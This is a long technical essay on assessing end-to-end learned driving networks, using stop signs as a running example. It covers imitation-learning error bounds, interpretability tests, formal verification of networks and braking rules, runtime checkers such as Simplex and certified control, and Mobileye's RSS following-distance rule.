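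*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the added cost when a network imitates an expert imperfectly. Suppose a drive has T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and the network departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at a given step, measured in situations the expert encounters. The network's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The bound is tight, because in some problems the cost does grow this way.

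*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The chance that the first error comes at step t is about ε. If the car never gets back on track, all T − t + 1 steps from t onward go wrong. Multiplying the two and summing over t gives an expected number of wrong steps of roughly εT²/2.

A ten-minute drive at ten decisions a second has T = 6,000 decisions. With an error rate ε of one in a million, and if no error led to another, the expected number of errors per drive would be εT = 0.006, or one error in about 167 drives. The bound is εT² = 36. The explanation above accounts for half of that, because 0.6 percent of drives contain a first error, which comes on average halfway through and leaves 3,000 bad decisions, and 0.006 × 3,000 = 18. Most drives would still be perfect, but in a very small number the car would go wrong and stay wrong. A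 real car that drifts 5 centimetres in its lane usually corrects itself, so 36 is a ceiling rather than a forecast. But 36 is 6,000 times 0.006, and we can't tell from the error rate on recorded drives where in that range a given car falls.

Corrective data narrows the gap. In the method that Ross and colleagues call DAgger (dataset aggregation), developers train a network on expert drives and then let it drive. An expert labels each situation the network reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain, and repeat. If ε now measures errors in the situations the network itself gets into, the excess cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert then takes over. If an expert could always recover within a second, u would be about 10 and the bound for the ten-minute drive would be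 0.06. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive. If an error can't be undone, such as rolling into the path of a lorry, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

The method is awkward on real roads, because someone would have to let a half-trained car approach junctions badly. Developers can create bad approaches artificially instead. Guan and colleagues say ChauffeurNet's developers did this by perturbing recorded drives. When the person supervising a car takes over, the recording also shows a recovery, but only from an error that person noticed.

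#### When the square applies

Theorists have since found the quadratic bound too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the square, even if it can query the expert as it learns. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the network can represent the expert's policy, the same weights are used at every step, and training penalises the network for assigning low probability to the expert's actions. If the whole drive also earns a single bounded score, the gap does not depend on the drive's length. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks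 did not make the imitator worse.

A driving network reuses the same weights at every step, as assumed, but the other assumptions fit driving less well. Some drivers stop at a stop sign and others roll through it, and the same driver may do both. Human drivers also have sensory information that the network lacks, so the network may be unable to represent what they do.

Continuous actions cause a more serious difficulty, because Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on the network often choosing exactly the expert's action, which is possible for a chess move but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. The error grows this way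 for any smooth, deterministic policy trained only on recordings, whichever algorithm trained it. The result doesn't apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time or choose among actions at random in a way that depends on the situation. It also doesn't apply to simple policies if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies the benefit of committing to k actions at a time. Over H steps, error can compound as 2^H for a policy that decides one step at a time, while the bound for a policy that commits to k actions is of order (k+1)^(H/k). For four seconds of driving (H = 40) and k = 8, these figures are about a trillion and 59,000. Both describe worst cases that no road car is likely to meet. Many driving networks output a path several seconds long, but a car that replans at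 every frame uses only the beginning of each path, so it may not get this benefit.

Some developers make the actions discrete by rounding steering and acceleration to a fixed set of values. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) find that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy is smooth. The choice between going and waiting at a stop sign may not be smooth, because a slightly shorter gap in traffic can reverse it.

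Mistakes by the expert also make it harder to learn from recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who takes a wrong action with probability η at each step. Once η exceeds roughly one divided by the number of steps, the number of demonstrations needed to learn the expert's error-free driving from recordings alone grows exponentially with the length of the task. For the ten-minute drive, that threshold is about one wrong action per drive. If the learner can ask the same fallible expert about the situations it reaches, polynomially many demonstrations are enough. The paper models random slips, not habits such as the rolling stop.

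An assessor can't apply any of these theorems to a particular car, since nobody knows whether the car meets their assumptions. But the theorems do give a firm reason not to accept a close match with recorded drives as evidence of safe driving. The car has to drive in the test, so that its own errors affect what it senses next.

### Whether learning by parts needs fewer examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two researchers at Mobileye, argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that end-to-end training is at a disadvantage because of the amount of data needed to train a system and to check it. Distinguishing a system that fails with probability ε from one that fails twice as often takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer than 1/(2ε), even the worse system will probably show no failures. They expect training to take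 several orders of magnitude more examples than checking.

A system made of parts can be verified with less data if it fails only when several parts fail together. Suppose a car misses a stop sign only when its camera misses the sign and its map lacks it. If each happens for one sign in 1,000 and the two are independent, the car misses one sign in a million. By the paper's formula, after m trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 12/m. Showing directly that the car misses fewer than one sign in a million therefore takes about 12 million signs. Showing that the camera and the map each miss fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 15,000, slightly more than 12,000 because both statements have to hold at once. Multiplying the two rates then gives one in a million. In the paper's own example, three parts each fail about once in a million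 times, and the system's failure rate, with a small allowance for dependence, is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

A failure rate that low is reason to doubt the independence assumption. The paper defends the assumption for vehicles because a car directly ahead is close and therefore easier to detect than an average car in the image. The assumption is harder to defend for stop signs, since a temporary sign at roadworks is missing from the map and also tends to look unusual. If the camera misses one in ten of the signs that the map lacks, the car misses one sign in 10,000, a hundred times more than the multiplication suggests. The 15,000 test signs would include only about 15 that the map lacked, too few to reveal the problem. The paper also sets aside failures that occur when every part works, assuming they are as rare as a burst tyre. In Elluswamy's examples of the puddle and the geese, a car could detect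 everything correctly and still choose badly.

Supporters of end-to-end driving can answer this argument by pointing to the size of current fleets. Twelve million stop signs was an enormous number for a test fleet in 2016. If each of the 1.3 million vehicles that receive Tesla's software passed one stop sign a day, they would pass 12 million in just over nine days. Driverless service in several cities also shows that the amount of training data needed is not prohibitive, at least for driving at that standard. But the large number is less useful for checking than it looks, because someone has to establish whether the car failed at each sign, a supervising driver may have braked first, and each new version of the network needs new evidence. The count is also far smaller for one particular kind of sign in one kind of weather.

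The other reply is that end-to-end training no longer has to rely on the driver's actions alone. Designs such as UniAD also learn from labelled objects and maps, and Guan and colleagues describe others that learn from a "teacher" network with access to the true state of a simulated world. The network can then learn about a sign directly from a labelled frame, instead of having to infer it from the driver's braking. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gives some theoretical support from outside driving. When a model produces an answer through a sequence of steps, the number of training examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps if training checks only the answer, but doesn't grow with the number of steps if training also checks the intermediate ones.

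This answers the concern about training well but the concern about checking poorly. The sign detector and the planner in such a network share most of their weights, so one bad internal feature can make both fail at once, and multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the chance of that happening. The 2016 argument about checking therefore still holds for a single network on its own. A developer who wants to multiply failure rates has to add a component that fails independently of the network.

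### Looking inside the network

Inspecting the network's internals might reduce the number of examples needed to check it from outside. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) sorts the available explanation methods into about nine kinds. Its table lists eight studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, and only one study that explains a network's internal representation after training. A saliency map that highlights the sign shows that the sign influenced the output for that image, but not what the network took the sign to be.

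#### Decoded outputs

The easiest thing to inspect is an output that engineers added for inspection, such as a list of detected signs. The list shows what the network detected, but the car's path depends on it only in some designs. In those, the planner takes the detected objects as input. In others, detection and planning run in parallel from shared earlier layers, so deleting the list would not change the path.

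Mismatches between the list and the car's behavior are the most useful cases. If the car stops on an approach where the list contains no sign, it probably stopped for something else. If the list contains the sign and the car drives on, the fault is probably in the network's planning rather than its detection. Engineers can search millions of logged approaches for both kinds of mismatch. When the list contains the sign and the car stops, as will usually happen, the assessor learns little about why it stopped.

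#### Probes

A probe can test for information that nobody trained the network to report. Engineers freeze the network, run it on frames with and without stop signs, and record the activations, which are the numbers its internal units produce. They train a small classifier to predict from those numbers alone whether a sign was present. If the classifier succeeds on new frames, the activations carry information about stop signs.

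The result depends a lot on the choice of frames. If every frame with a sign shows a junction and every frame without one shows open road, the probe may be detecting junctions rather than signs. A fair test needs frames of junctions without signs and of signs that face another lane. The probe must also be simple, because a powerful one could learn to recognise signs by itself from image detail that survives in the activations. Engineers can check for this by training the same probe on the activations of a network with random weights. Even a well-designed probe shows only that the information is present. The network could represent the sign accurately but brake because of the car ahead. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

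#### Interventions

Engineers need an experiment to find out whether the path depends on the sign. The simplest is to edit the sign out of a recorded approach, leave everything else alone, and run the network again. If it still plans to stop, it was using another cue. They can also add a sign to a junction that has none. Vision networks can misread altered signs, so an edited image has to look natural for the result to mean much. Engineers can run the same experiment inside the network by finding the activations that represent the sign, erasing them, and comparing the paths before and after.

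Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did an audit of this kind at the Chinese carmaker Geely. They examined SparseDrive, a research planner that, like others of its type, keeps a separate bundle of numbers for each object it detects. The audit removes one bundle at a time and measures how far the planned path moves. This influence, I, is scaled so that the most influential object in the frame scores 1. The audit also uses the object's position, speed and type to calculate a plausibility score, ρ, for whether it could physically affect the car. The suspicion score is essentially I × (1 − ρ), with an extra term for influence that varies between environments. A parked trailer well off the road with I = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05 would score about 0.86. The audit never flags objects with ρ above a set level, such as the car directly ahead.

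On an artificial benchmark where researchers had set in advance which objects were relevant, the audit identified the irrelevant ones that the planner relied on with an F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of flagged objects that were flagged correctly with the share of objects that should have been flagged and were; 1 is perfect.) The next-best method that needed no retraining scored 0.50. On real recordings, relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence on SparseDrive's path as irrelevant ones, which is encouraging, but in some frames an irrelevant object influenced the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing such irrelevant objects changed the standard scores for matching recorded drives by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores barely reflect whether a planner relies on the right things.

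The audit would misjudge stops at stop signs. A sign stands still beside the road and will never collide with the car, so its ρ would be close to zero. Applied unchanged, the formula would flag a planner that properly stopped for the sign, but pass one that stopped only because the car ahead had braked, since that car is physically relevant. The reason to stop at a sign is legal, so the audit can count it as a good reason only if someone adds to the test the written rule that the network lacks.

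Engineers learn less from even a perfect intervention than from reading a line of code. Erasing the sign shows that this stop, in this scene, depended on it, but at dusk the network may rely on something else. Erasing a feature can also put the network into an internal state that no real road would produce. Engineers can learn a good deal by repeating the experiment across thousands of scenes, but they are again testing only a sample. Each test is still more informative than watching an ordinary stop, because a few dozen edited approaches can show whether the car stops for the sign or the junction, which a thousand ordinary stops can't.

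### Reasons given in words

Some recent systems produce written explanations of their driving. A vision-language-action model, a network usually built on a language model, takes in images and produces both text and driving actions. It can output "stop sign ahead, slowing to a halt" before it outputs the path. This sentence resembles the rule an assessor would like to read, but the network learned to write it from examples, just as it learned to brake. The sentence may therefore reflect what good drivers say at stop signs and have no connection with why this car stopped.

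Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this connection on videos of road accidents. They trained five vision-language models, with between 1 and 7 billion weights, to describe the scene and then choose among stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Each model had two versions, which differed only in that one also had to write, before choosing, what would have had to be different for the accident not to happen (counterfactual reasoning).

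The reasoning did change the decisions. All five models correctly chose to stop more often, by 6 to 24 percentage points, and correctly kept their speed less often, by up to 16 points. In the model with the largest shift, correct stops rose from 22 to 46 percent and correct decisions to keep speed fell from 59 to 45 percent. Further training by reinforcement learning did not remove the shift. So the models had become more cautious in general, including when they should have kept their speed.

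Oh and Lee then masked objects in the videos. People changed their decision only when the masked object was the one causing the danger. The models changed theirs about equally often whether the masked object was the cause or an irrelevant one. The reasoning step also did not meaningfully change which parts of the image the models attended to. The written reasons therefore affected the models' decisions without making those decisions depend on the evidence the reasons described.

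The result may not carry over to the much larger networks in commercial cars, because the experiment used small models, videos of accidents rather than stop signs, and only one style of reasoning. It still gives assessors a test to demand from any company that offers written reasons as evidence. The tester edits the stop sign out of the video and runs the model again. If the sentence about the sign disappears but the car still stops, the sentence did not give the reason for stopping. If the sentence remains, it describes a sign that is not in the video.

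## What can be proved mathematically about a driving network

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, whereas watching the car, editing its images and masking objects test a network only on a sample. To verify a network formally, an engineer chooses a set of inputs and a property that the output must have, then uses a program to try to prove that the output has that property for every input in the set. For example, the set might contain every image in which each pixel differs only slightly from the same pixel in one photograph of a stop sign, and the property might be that the network brakes.

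### Calculating bounds on the output

A single neuron is enough to show the method. Let its output be

y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ is how strongly the earlier layers respond to a red octagon, and x₂ is how strongly they respond to a green light. The car brakes if y is above 0.8. Suppose that for the chosen images x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when x₁ is as small and x₂ as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. It is highest in the opposite case, 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. So y always lies between 0.9 and 1.5, and the car brakes for every combination in the set.

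A verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer, using the ranges from one layer as the inputs to the next, a method called bound propagation. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the verifier has proved the property. If it does, the network may break the property, or the calculated range may be too wide.

Ranges become too wide because the simple method does not track how neurons depend on each other. In the same example, a second neuron, z = max(0, x₁ − x₂), would lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the next layer could compute y − z. Both neurons are always positive here, so y − z equals x₁ and lies between 0.6 and 0.8. But a verifier that keeps only the ranges of y and z must allow for y = 0.9 together with z = 0.7, even though y is 0.9 only when x₂ is 0.3, and z is 0.7 only when x₂ is 0.1. It therefore computes a range of 0.2 to 1.2 for y − z, five times as wide as the true range.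 If the braking threshold at this layer were 0.5, the car would always brake, but the verifier could not prove that it would.

The error in the bounds grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compared a tighter method with a version that used simple ranges for some neurons. The bounds differed by about 2 to 6 units in four-layer networks and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

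The tighter method, CROWN, bounds the output with linear functions of the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out in the example. It still loses some precision at the bend in max(0, a). If a can be anywhere from −1 to 3, CROWN's upper line is 0.75(a + 1), which allows an output of 0.75 at a = 0, where the true output is 0. A verifier can remove this error by treating a < 0 and a ≥ 0 as separate cases, but 30 such neurons can produce 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. The problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, and every known method that always reaches an answer can take exponentially long in the worst case.

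Verifiers often run out of memory first. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin's verifier needed about 1.5 gigabytes to store the slopes of its lines while working through thousands of cases in parallel.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks. The largest network among them is an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of its problems let one pixel vary, and others let all of them vary. Someone proposed each listed problem, but no tool has necessarily solved it.

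Completed proofs for image networks tend to be for smaller networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report one for a classifier from the 2024 competition, but sources disagree about the classifier's size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give about 95 megabytes of weights, which would be about 24 million weights at four bytes each, while Kaulen and colleagues list the competition's networks for the same images at under 4 million.

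Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are even harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a vision transformer benchmark from 2023. Its networks have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, because their designers removed most of the layers to make verification feasible. They sort small images into ten categories and get only about 60 percent right. By comparison, even the small vision-language models in Oh and Lee's experiment had at least a billion weights.

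The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its number of inputs as well as its number of weights. The 2025 list also includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. Verification takes much less work when two input values vary than when 150,000 pixel values do.

One benchmark uses three networks that recognise German road signs, with roughly 0.9 to 1.8 million weights and input images between 30 and 64 pixels wide. The designers picked three test images for each network and set five limits on how much each pixel could change. For each image and limit, the task is to determine whether any allowed change could alter the network's answer. A successful proof would show that the network gives one small image of a sign the same label under all those changes, but it would not cover braking or the same sign seen from a metre further back.

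### Proving steering between the test conditions

In September 2026, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher applied bound propagation to end-to-end steering in *Testing Between the Test Cases* by reducing the input to a single varying number. They trained four small networks in CARLA, an open driving simulator, to steer from one camera while a separate controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another also in fog, at night and in low sun. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons and learned from larger "teacher" networks, which were too big to verify.

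At points along each route, the simulator rendered a clear image and, from exactly the same position, an image in fog, at night or in low sun. The verified set contains every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

A conventional set of pixel changes large enough to include a night-time image would also include images no camera could produce. In a blend, only the parameter s varies. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering on each piece.

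They then needed a limit on how far the steering could safely change. The simulated car has 0.668 metres to spare on either side of its lane. At 20 miles per hour, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up that space in 1.85 seconds. The researchers chose 1.85 seconds to match the point at which cars began to leave the highway lane, and used the same value for the arterial road. A network passes if no choice of s, even one that varies from point to point, shifts its average steering along the route by more than 0.84 degrees from its steering in clear conditions.

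The proof's verdict agreed with simulated driving in 10 of the 12 cases with fog, night or low sun, and it never passed a network that left its lane. In the other two cases, the network trained in all conditions stayed in its lane on the arterial road in fog and at night but did not pass, because blends chosen separately at each point could shift its average steering to about 1.2 times the limit. These are real violations of the stated property, although fog is unlikely to thicken and thin in exactly the worst pattern.

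Ghalan and colleagues also report using the proof to find failures between the tested conditions. On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's steering shifted by 0.37 times the limit in full low sun but by 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60. The network would therefore have passed a check of full low sun alone, yet the car left its lane on every lap driven in that condition. The peak at 0.60 can't explain those departures, because the calculated shift in full low sun was well within the limit. A likelier explanation is that errors built up and took the camera to positions that the proof never covered.

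The guarantee has other gaps. It covers a continuous range of fog, but only at points about 14 metres apart. The intermediate levels of fog are blends of a clear and a foggy image, which may not look like thinner fog. The proof bounds only how much the steering changes from its clear-weather value, which may itself be poor. One network that passed the check for low sun strayed 2.19 feet from the lane centre when it drove, the full distance allowed. The study excluded intersections, and therefore stop signs, as well as rain and real roads.

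Even so, each calculation took only a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as one simulated drive. Testing every combination of just ten fog strengths at the 133 points on the arterial road would take 10¹³³ drives.

### Proving that the car can stop in time

A different kind of proof leaves out the images and treats the car as a moving object with brakes. It uses differential dynamic logic, which combines the steps of a control program with the equations of motion. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a stop sign as their example. The car is at position x with speed v, the sign is at m, and the brakes can slow the car at a rate b. The car can stop in time if its braking distance is no more than the distance to the sign:

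v²/(2b) ≤ m − x

The controller makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate at rate A only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

The extra term covers the distance the car travels and the speed it gains before the next choice. At 13.4 metres per second with b = 8, the braking distance is 11.2 metres. If A = 2 and ε = 0.1 seconds, the car may accelerate only when it is at least 12.9 metres from the sign.

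The proof shows that the first inequality, once true, stays true. Under full braking, v² and 2b(m − x) fall by the same amount for every metre travelled, so the inequality still holds. The controller accelerates only if the inequality will also hold at its next choice. Since v² can't be negative, the car never passes the sign, however many choices the controller makes. The result holds for all b > 0, ε > 0 and A ≥ 0, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X can check every step.

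*Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proves a similar result for a car approaching a fixed obstacle when an unpredictable disturbance can weaken the brakes by up to d. The braking distance becomes v²/(2(b − d)). In the example, a d of 3 increases this distance from 11.2 to 18 metres.

This kind of safety leaves out much of good driving. A car could speed up 13 metres before the sign, then brake as hard as it can, and still satisfy the proof, but it would alarm its passengers. The model also lacks the temporal-logic conditions for waiting and then crossing.

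### The proof for a neural highway controller

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried to connect such a proof to a trained network. Their network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others, and chooses to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. They first proved a rule for following another car. If both cars braked, the car behind would have to stop before it reached the one in front, even if its own brakes were at their weakest and the other car's at their strongest. At 13.4 metres per second, with braking rates of 5 and 8, this takes a gap of at least 6.7 metres between the cars, plus an allowance for reaction time. Any controller that follows the rule avoids a collision for as long as it drives, provided that these assumptions hold:

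- The road is a single straight lane, and no car reverses or exceeds a known top speed.
- The controller knows the exact positions and speeds.
- It makes a new choice within a fixed maximum time.
- The car's own brakes always reach a known minimum strength, and the other car never brakes or accelerates beyond known limits.
- A collision is still avoidable at the start.

Checking the network took further assumptions, including that each additional car ahead is faster than the one behind it.

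In 2025, Prebet and colleagues proved that a driving rule is safe, but the first network they checked did not follow it. The verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network could choose an unsafe action. They then trained a second, smaller network with more emergency braking in its training, and it drove 1,000 simulated runs against a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions for this network. Simulations started from examples in those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car in front. Forty of these occurred even when the network's car made an emergency stop, and were caused by the simulator's coarse time steps.

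The researchers also found that braking worked differently in the written model and the simulator. In the model, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's original settings it lowered the car's target speed by 5 metres per second. If a car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking reduced the target to 15 and the car sped up. The researchers had to change this setting before the proof could apply to the simulated car.

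### The missing definition of a stop-sign image

The stop-sign proof needs m, the position of the sign. Fulton and colleagues point out that no sensor supplies this number. The car has to work it out from camera images, and a proof covering this step would need a set containing every image in which a stop sign governs the car's lane.

Nobody knows how to write down the set of all images that show a real stop sign. A verifier needs that set expressed as conditions on pixel values, such as "this pixel's red value lies between 0.7 and 0.9". But the sign may be near or far, faded, tilted, wet or half behind a branch, and each change alters thousands of pixels together. The conditions would also have to exclude a picture of a stop sign printed on a lorry, which has almost the same pixels as a real one. Anyone who could write them would already have a stop-sign detector that needed no training.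 In 2018, Fulton and Platzer wrote that specifying correct perception "remains an open problem", and Ghalan and colleagues still regard describing the disturbances, rather than solving the mathematics, as the main limit on such proofs.

Researchers therefore prove something narrower. Some proofs cover small changes to a known image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and if each may rise or fall by one brightness level, there are more than 10⁵⁸⁰⁰ possible images, which all look the same to a person. Other researchers, including Prebet and colleagues, assume that perception has already supplied the correct positions.

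A third group uses a neural network that generates images. In one benchmark listed by Kaulen and colleagues, the generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs. The same could be done for a stop sign, and the proof would then cover real changes in distance and appearance. But it would cover only images that the generator can produce, and somebody would have to show that these include what a camera records on the road.

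Fulton and colleagues suggest proving properties that don't depend on a definition of the sign. For example, objects don't vanish, so if the network reports a sign 40 metres ahead and the car moves forward one metre, it should then report the sign at 39 metres. A network that never detects the sign would pass this test. Verifying even this property would take new tools, because the tools for image networks didn't model time and those for moving cars could handle only a few variables.

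### What a partial proof is worth

Supporters of formal methods reply that a proof can be useful without covering everything. Fulton and Platzer argue that testing alone can't establish the safety of such complex cars, and that verification reduces the burden by "ruling out entire classes of errant behavior". The stop-sign proof shows that a car that follows the rule and has the sign's correct location will never approach too fast to stop, so testers can concentrate on perception.

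The reply is convincing for braking. The proof covers every speed and distance in the model, and it still holds after retraining because the rule does not depend on the network's weights. Fulton and colleagues contrast this with purely statistical evidence, which engineers would have to collect again after even a small change. Bounds on a particular network must also be recalculated when its weights change, but this takes only minutes for a network as small as Ghalan's. Failed proofs are useful too. Prebet and colleagues' verifier found thousands of crashes that 1,000 crash-free runs had missed.

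The case for proof is much less convincing for perception, where the classes of failure that a proof can rule out are narrow and may account for few real failures. A proof about braking, like correct planner code, does not help a car that fails to recognise the sign. It also applies only to a car that obeys the braking rule. Neither of Prebet and colleagues' networks obeyed it unaided, and the second had just two layers of 16 neurons. For a network of commercial size, the practical option is to enforce the rule while the car is driving.

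## Putting a checker with written rules around the learned driver

Enforcing a rule on the road requires a second component, which engineers call a runtime guard or checker. Each time the network proposes a path, perhaps ten times a second, the checker works out where that path would take the car and tests the result against written rules. The car follows the path if it passes; otherwise the checker substitutes a safer action, usually braking. Near a stop sign, the rule could be the braking inequality from the stop-sign proof. The checker would then allow any path that leaves the car able to stop before the line, and brake if the next path would make that impossible.

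Nobody then has to prove anything about the network, but an assessor has to be satisfied that the checker's rules are right, that its code carries them out, that its inputs are true, that the action it substitutes is safe and that the network can't bypass it. Only a small program can meet that standard with reasonable effort. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Proving it correct took about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

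### From aircraft to cars

The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller that performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

Simplex is a general architecture for such pairs. It runs a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, beside a simple one that engineers have built and checked conservatively. The designers define a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The system switches to the simple controller at the edge of the recovery region. At a stop sign, the safe region is every position short of the line. A car 5 metres from the line at 13.4 metres per second is still in the safe region but has already left the recovery region, because even braking at 8 metres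 per second squared, it needs 11.2 metres to stop. The simple controller therefore has to take over earlier, before the car has broken any rule.

Simplex uses the car's state to decide which of two controllers should drive. In a doer–checker design, the checker examines the doer's proposed action instead. The checker doesn't need to know how to drive, since judging whether a path crosses a line is easier than finding a good path through traffic. But the car needs a fallback for when the checker rejects a path, such as a stored path that stops it.

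Both designs depend on an accurate picture of the surroundings. Chow and colleagues argue that getting this picture is a much bigger problem for cars than control, because interpreting data from cameras and other sensors is more complicated and error-prone.

### Making the driver supply the evidence

One way around this would be to give the checker simple perception of its own. Chow and colleagues rejected that idea. They say a checker should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), honest (it intervenes only when there is a real risk) and sound (it keeps the car safe in a wide range of conditions), and they argue that a conventional checker can't be all three.

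Their example is falling snow, which reflects the laser pulses that lidar uses to measure distance. If a simple checker ignores nearby reflections until they make up a tenth of all the points, it may let the car hit a motorcycle that produces fewer points than that threshold. If the threshold is lower, the checker will also brake for snow on an empty road. Software to filter out the snow would solve the problem, but would probably make the checker too complex to verify.

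In certified control, the learned driver sends the checker a certificate containing its proposed action, sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation of those readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the driver can choose which readings to include but can't invent them. To continue straight ahead, it must select lidar points that cover the lane without large gaps. Each point shows that the laser travelled that far without hitting anything. In snow, the driver has to filter out the points produced by snowflakes, which is difficult, while the checker only has to look for gaps in the points that remain.

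Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When they made the driver wrongly discard the cables as snow, the missing points left a gap and the checker rejected the certificate. The checker was 82 lines of code, and the driver's side was 2,231. The spacing they chose between points would reveal a car 96 metres ahead but not a motorcycle at that distance. Closer spacing would find smaller obstacles but take longer to check.

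This method works less well for stop signs. A laser reflection is physical evidence that a stretch of road is empty, but it can't show that no stop sign governs the driver's lane, which a driver proposing to carry on through a junction would have to show. Chow and colleagues had a similar difficulty with lane markings. Their checker tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, are the right distance apart and match bright edges in a signed image, but they trust this certificate less because markings are a social convention. A signed map could provide evidence that a junction has no permanent stop sign, but it couldn't rule out a temporary one that road workers put up that morning.

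### A written rule for following distance

RSS, the safety model that Mobileye uses, is a well-known set of rules for a checker. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, bases it on five principles: the car should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on right of way, should take care where visibility is limited, and should avoid a crash if it can without causing another.

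For two cars travelling in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c))

The rear car has speed v and the front car w. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than c. Suppose both cars travel at 13.4 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 5 and c = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels at most 7 metres before it responds and 20.7 metres while it brakes, and the front car takes at least 11.2 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 16.5 metres.

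When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has time ρ to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The paper proves by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The gap is safe when the car sets off, and each time it becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the car before a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS, with theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

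The guarantee needs much the same assumptions as the car-following rule that Prebet and colleagues proved. Nobody can know the true value of c for an unfamiliar car. A high value covers more cars but makes the driving overcautious. If c were infinite, the safe gap in the example would be 27.7 metres, as though the front car were already stopped. The paper argues that regulators should set these values, because they determine what a driver may reasonably assume about others.

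RSS does not include the legal duty to stop at a stop sign. Under RSS, the sign only gives one road priority over another. A car on the minor road must remain able to stop before the junction, or enter only when traffic on the main road can brake in time. If the junction is empty and the view is clear, a car could roll across the line at walking pace and still comply with RSS.

### The checker at the stop sign

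The checker therefore needs a separate rule for the sign. Suppose the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second, takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It travels 6.7 metres before braking and 29.9 metres while braking, so the checker must have the sign's position when the car is still about 37 metres away. If the position arrives when the car is 25 metres away, the car has to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared. At 15 metres, it would have to brake at 10.8, well above the 8 in the stop-sign proof, so it would probably cross the line.

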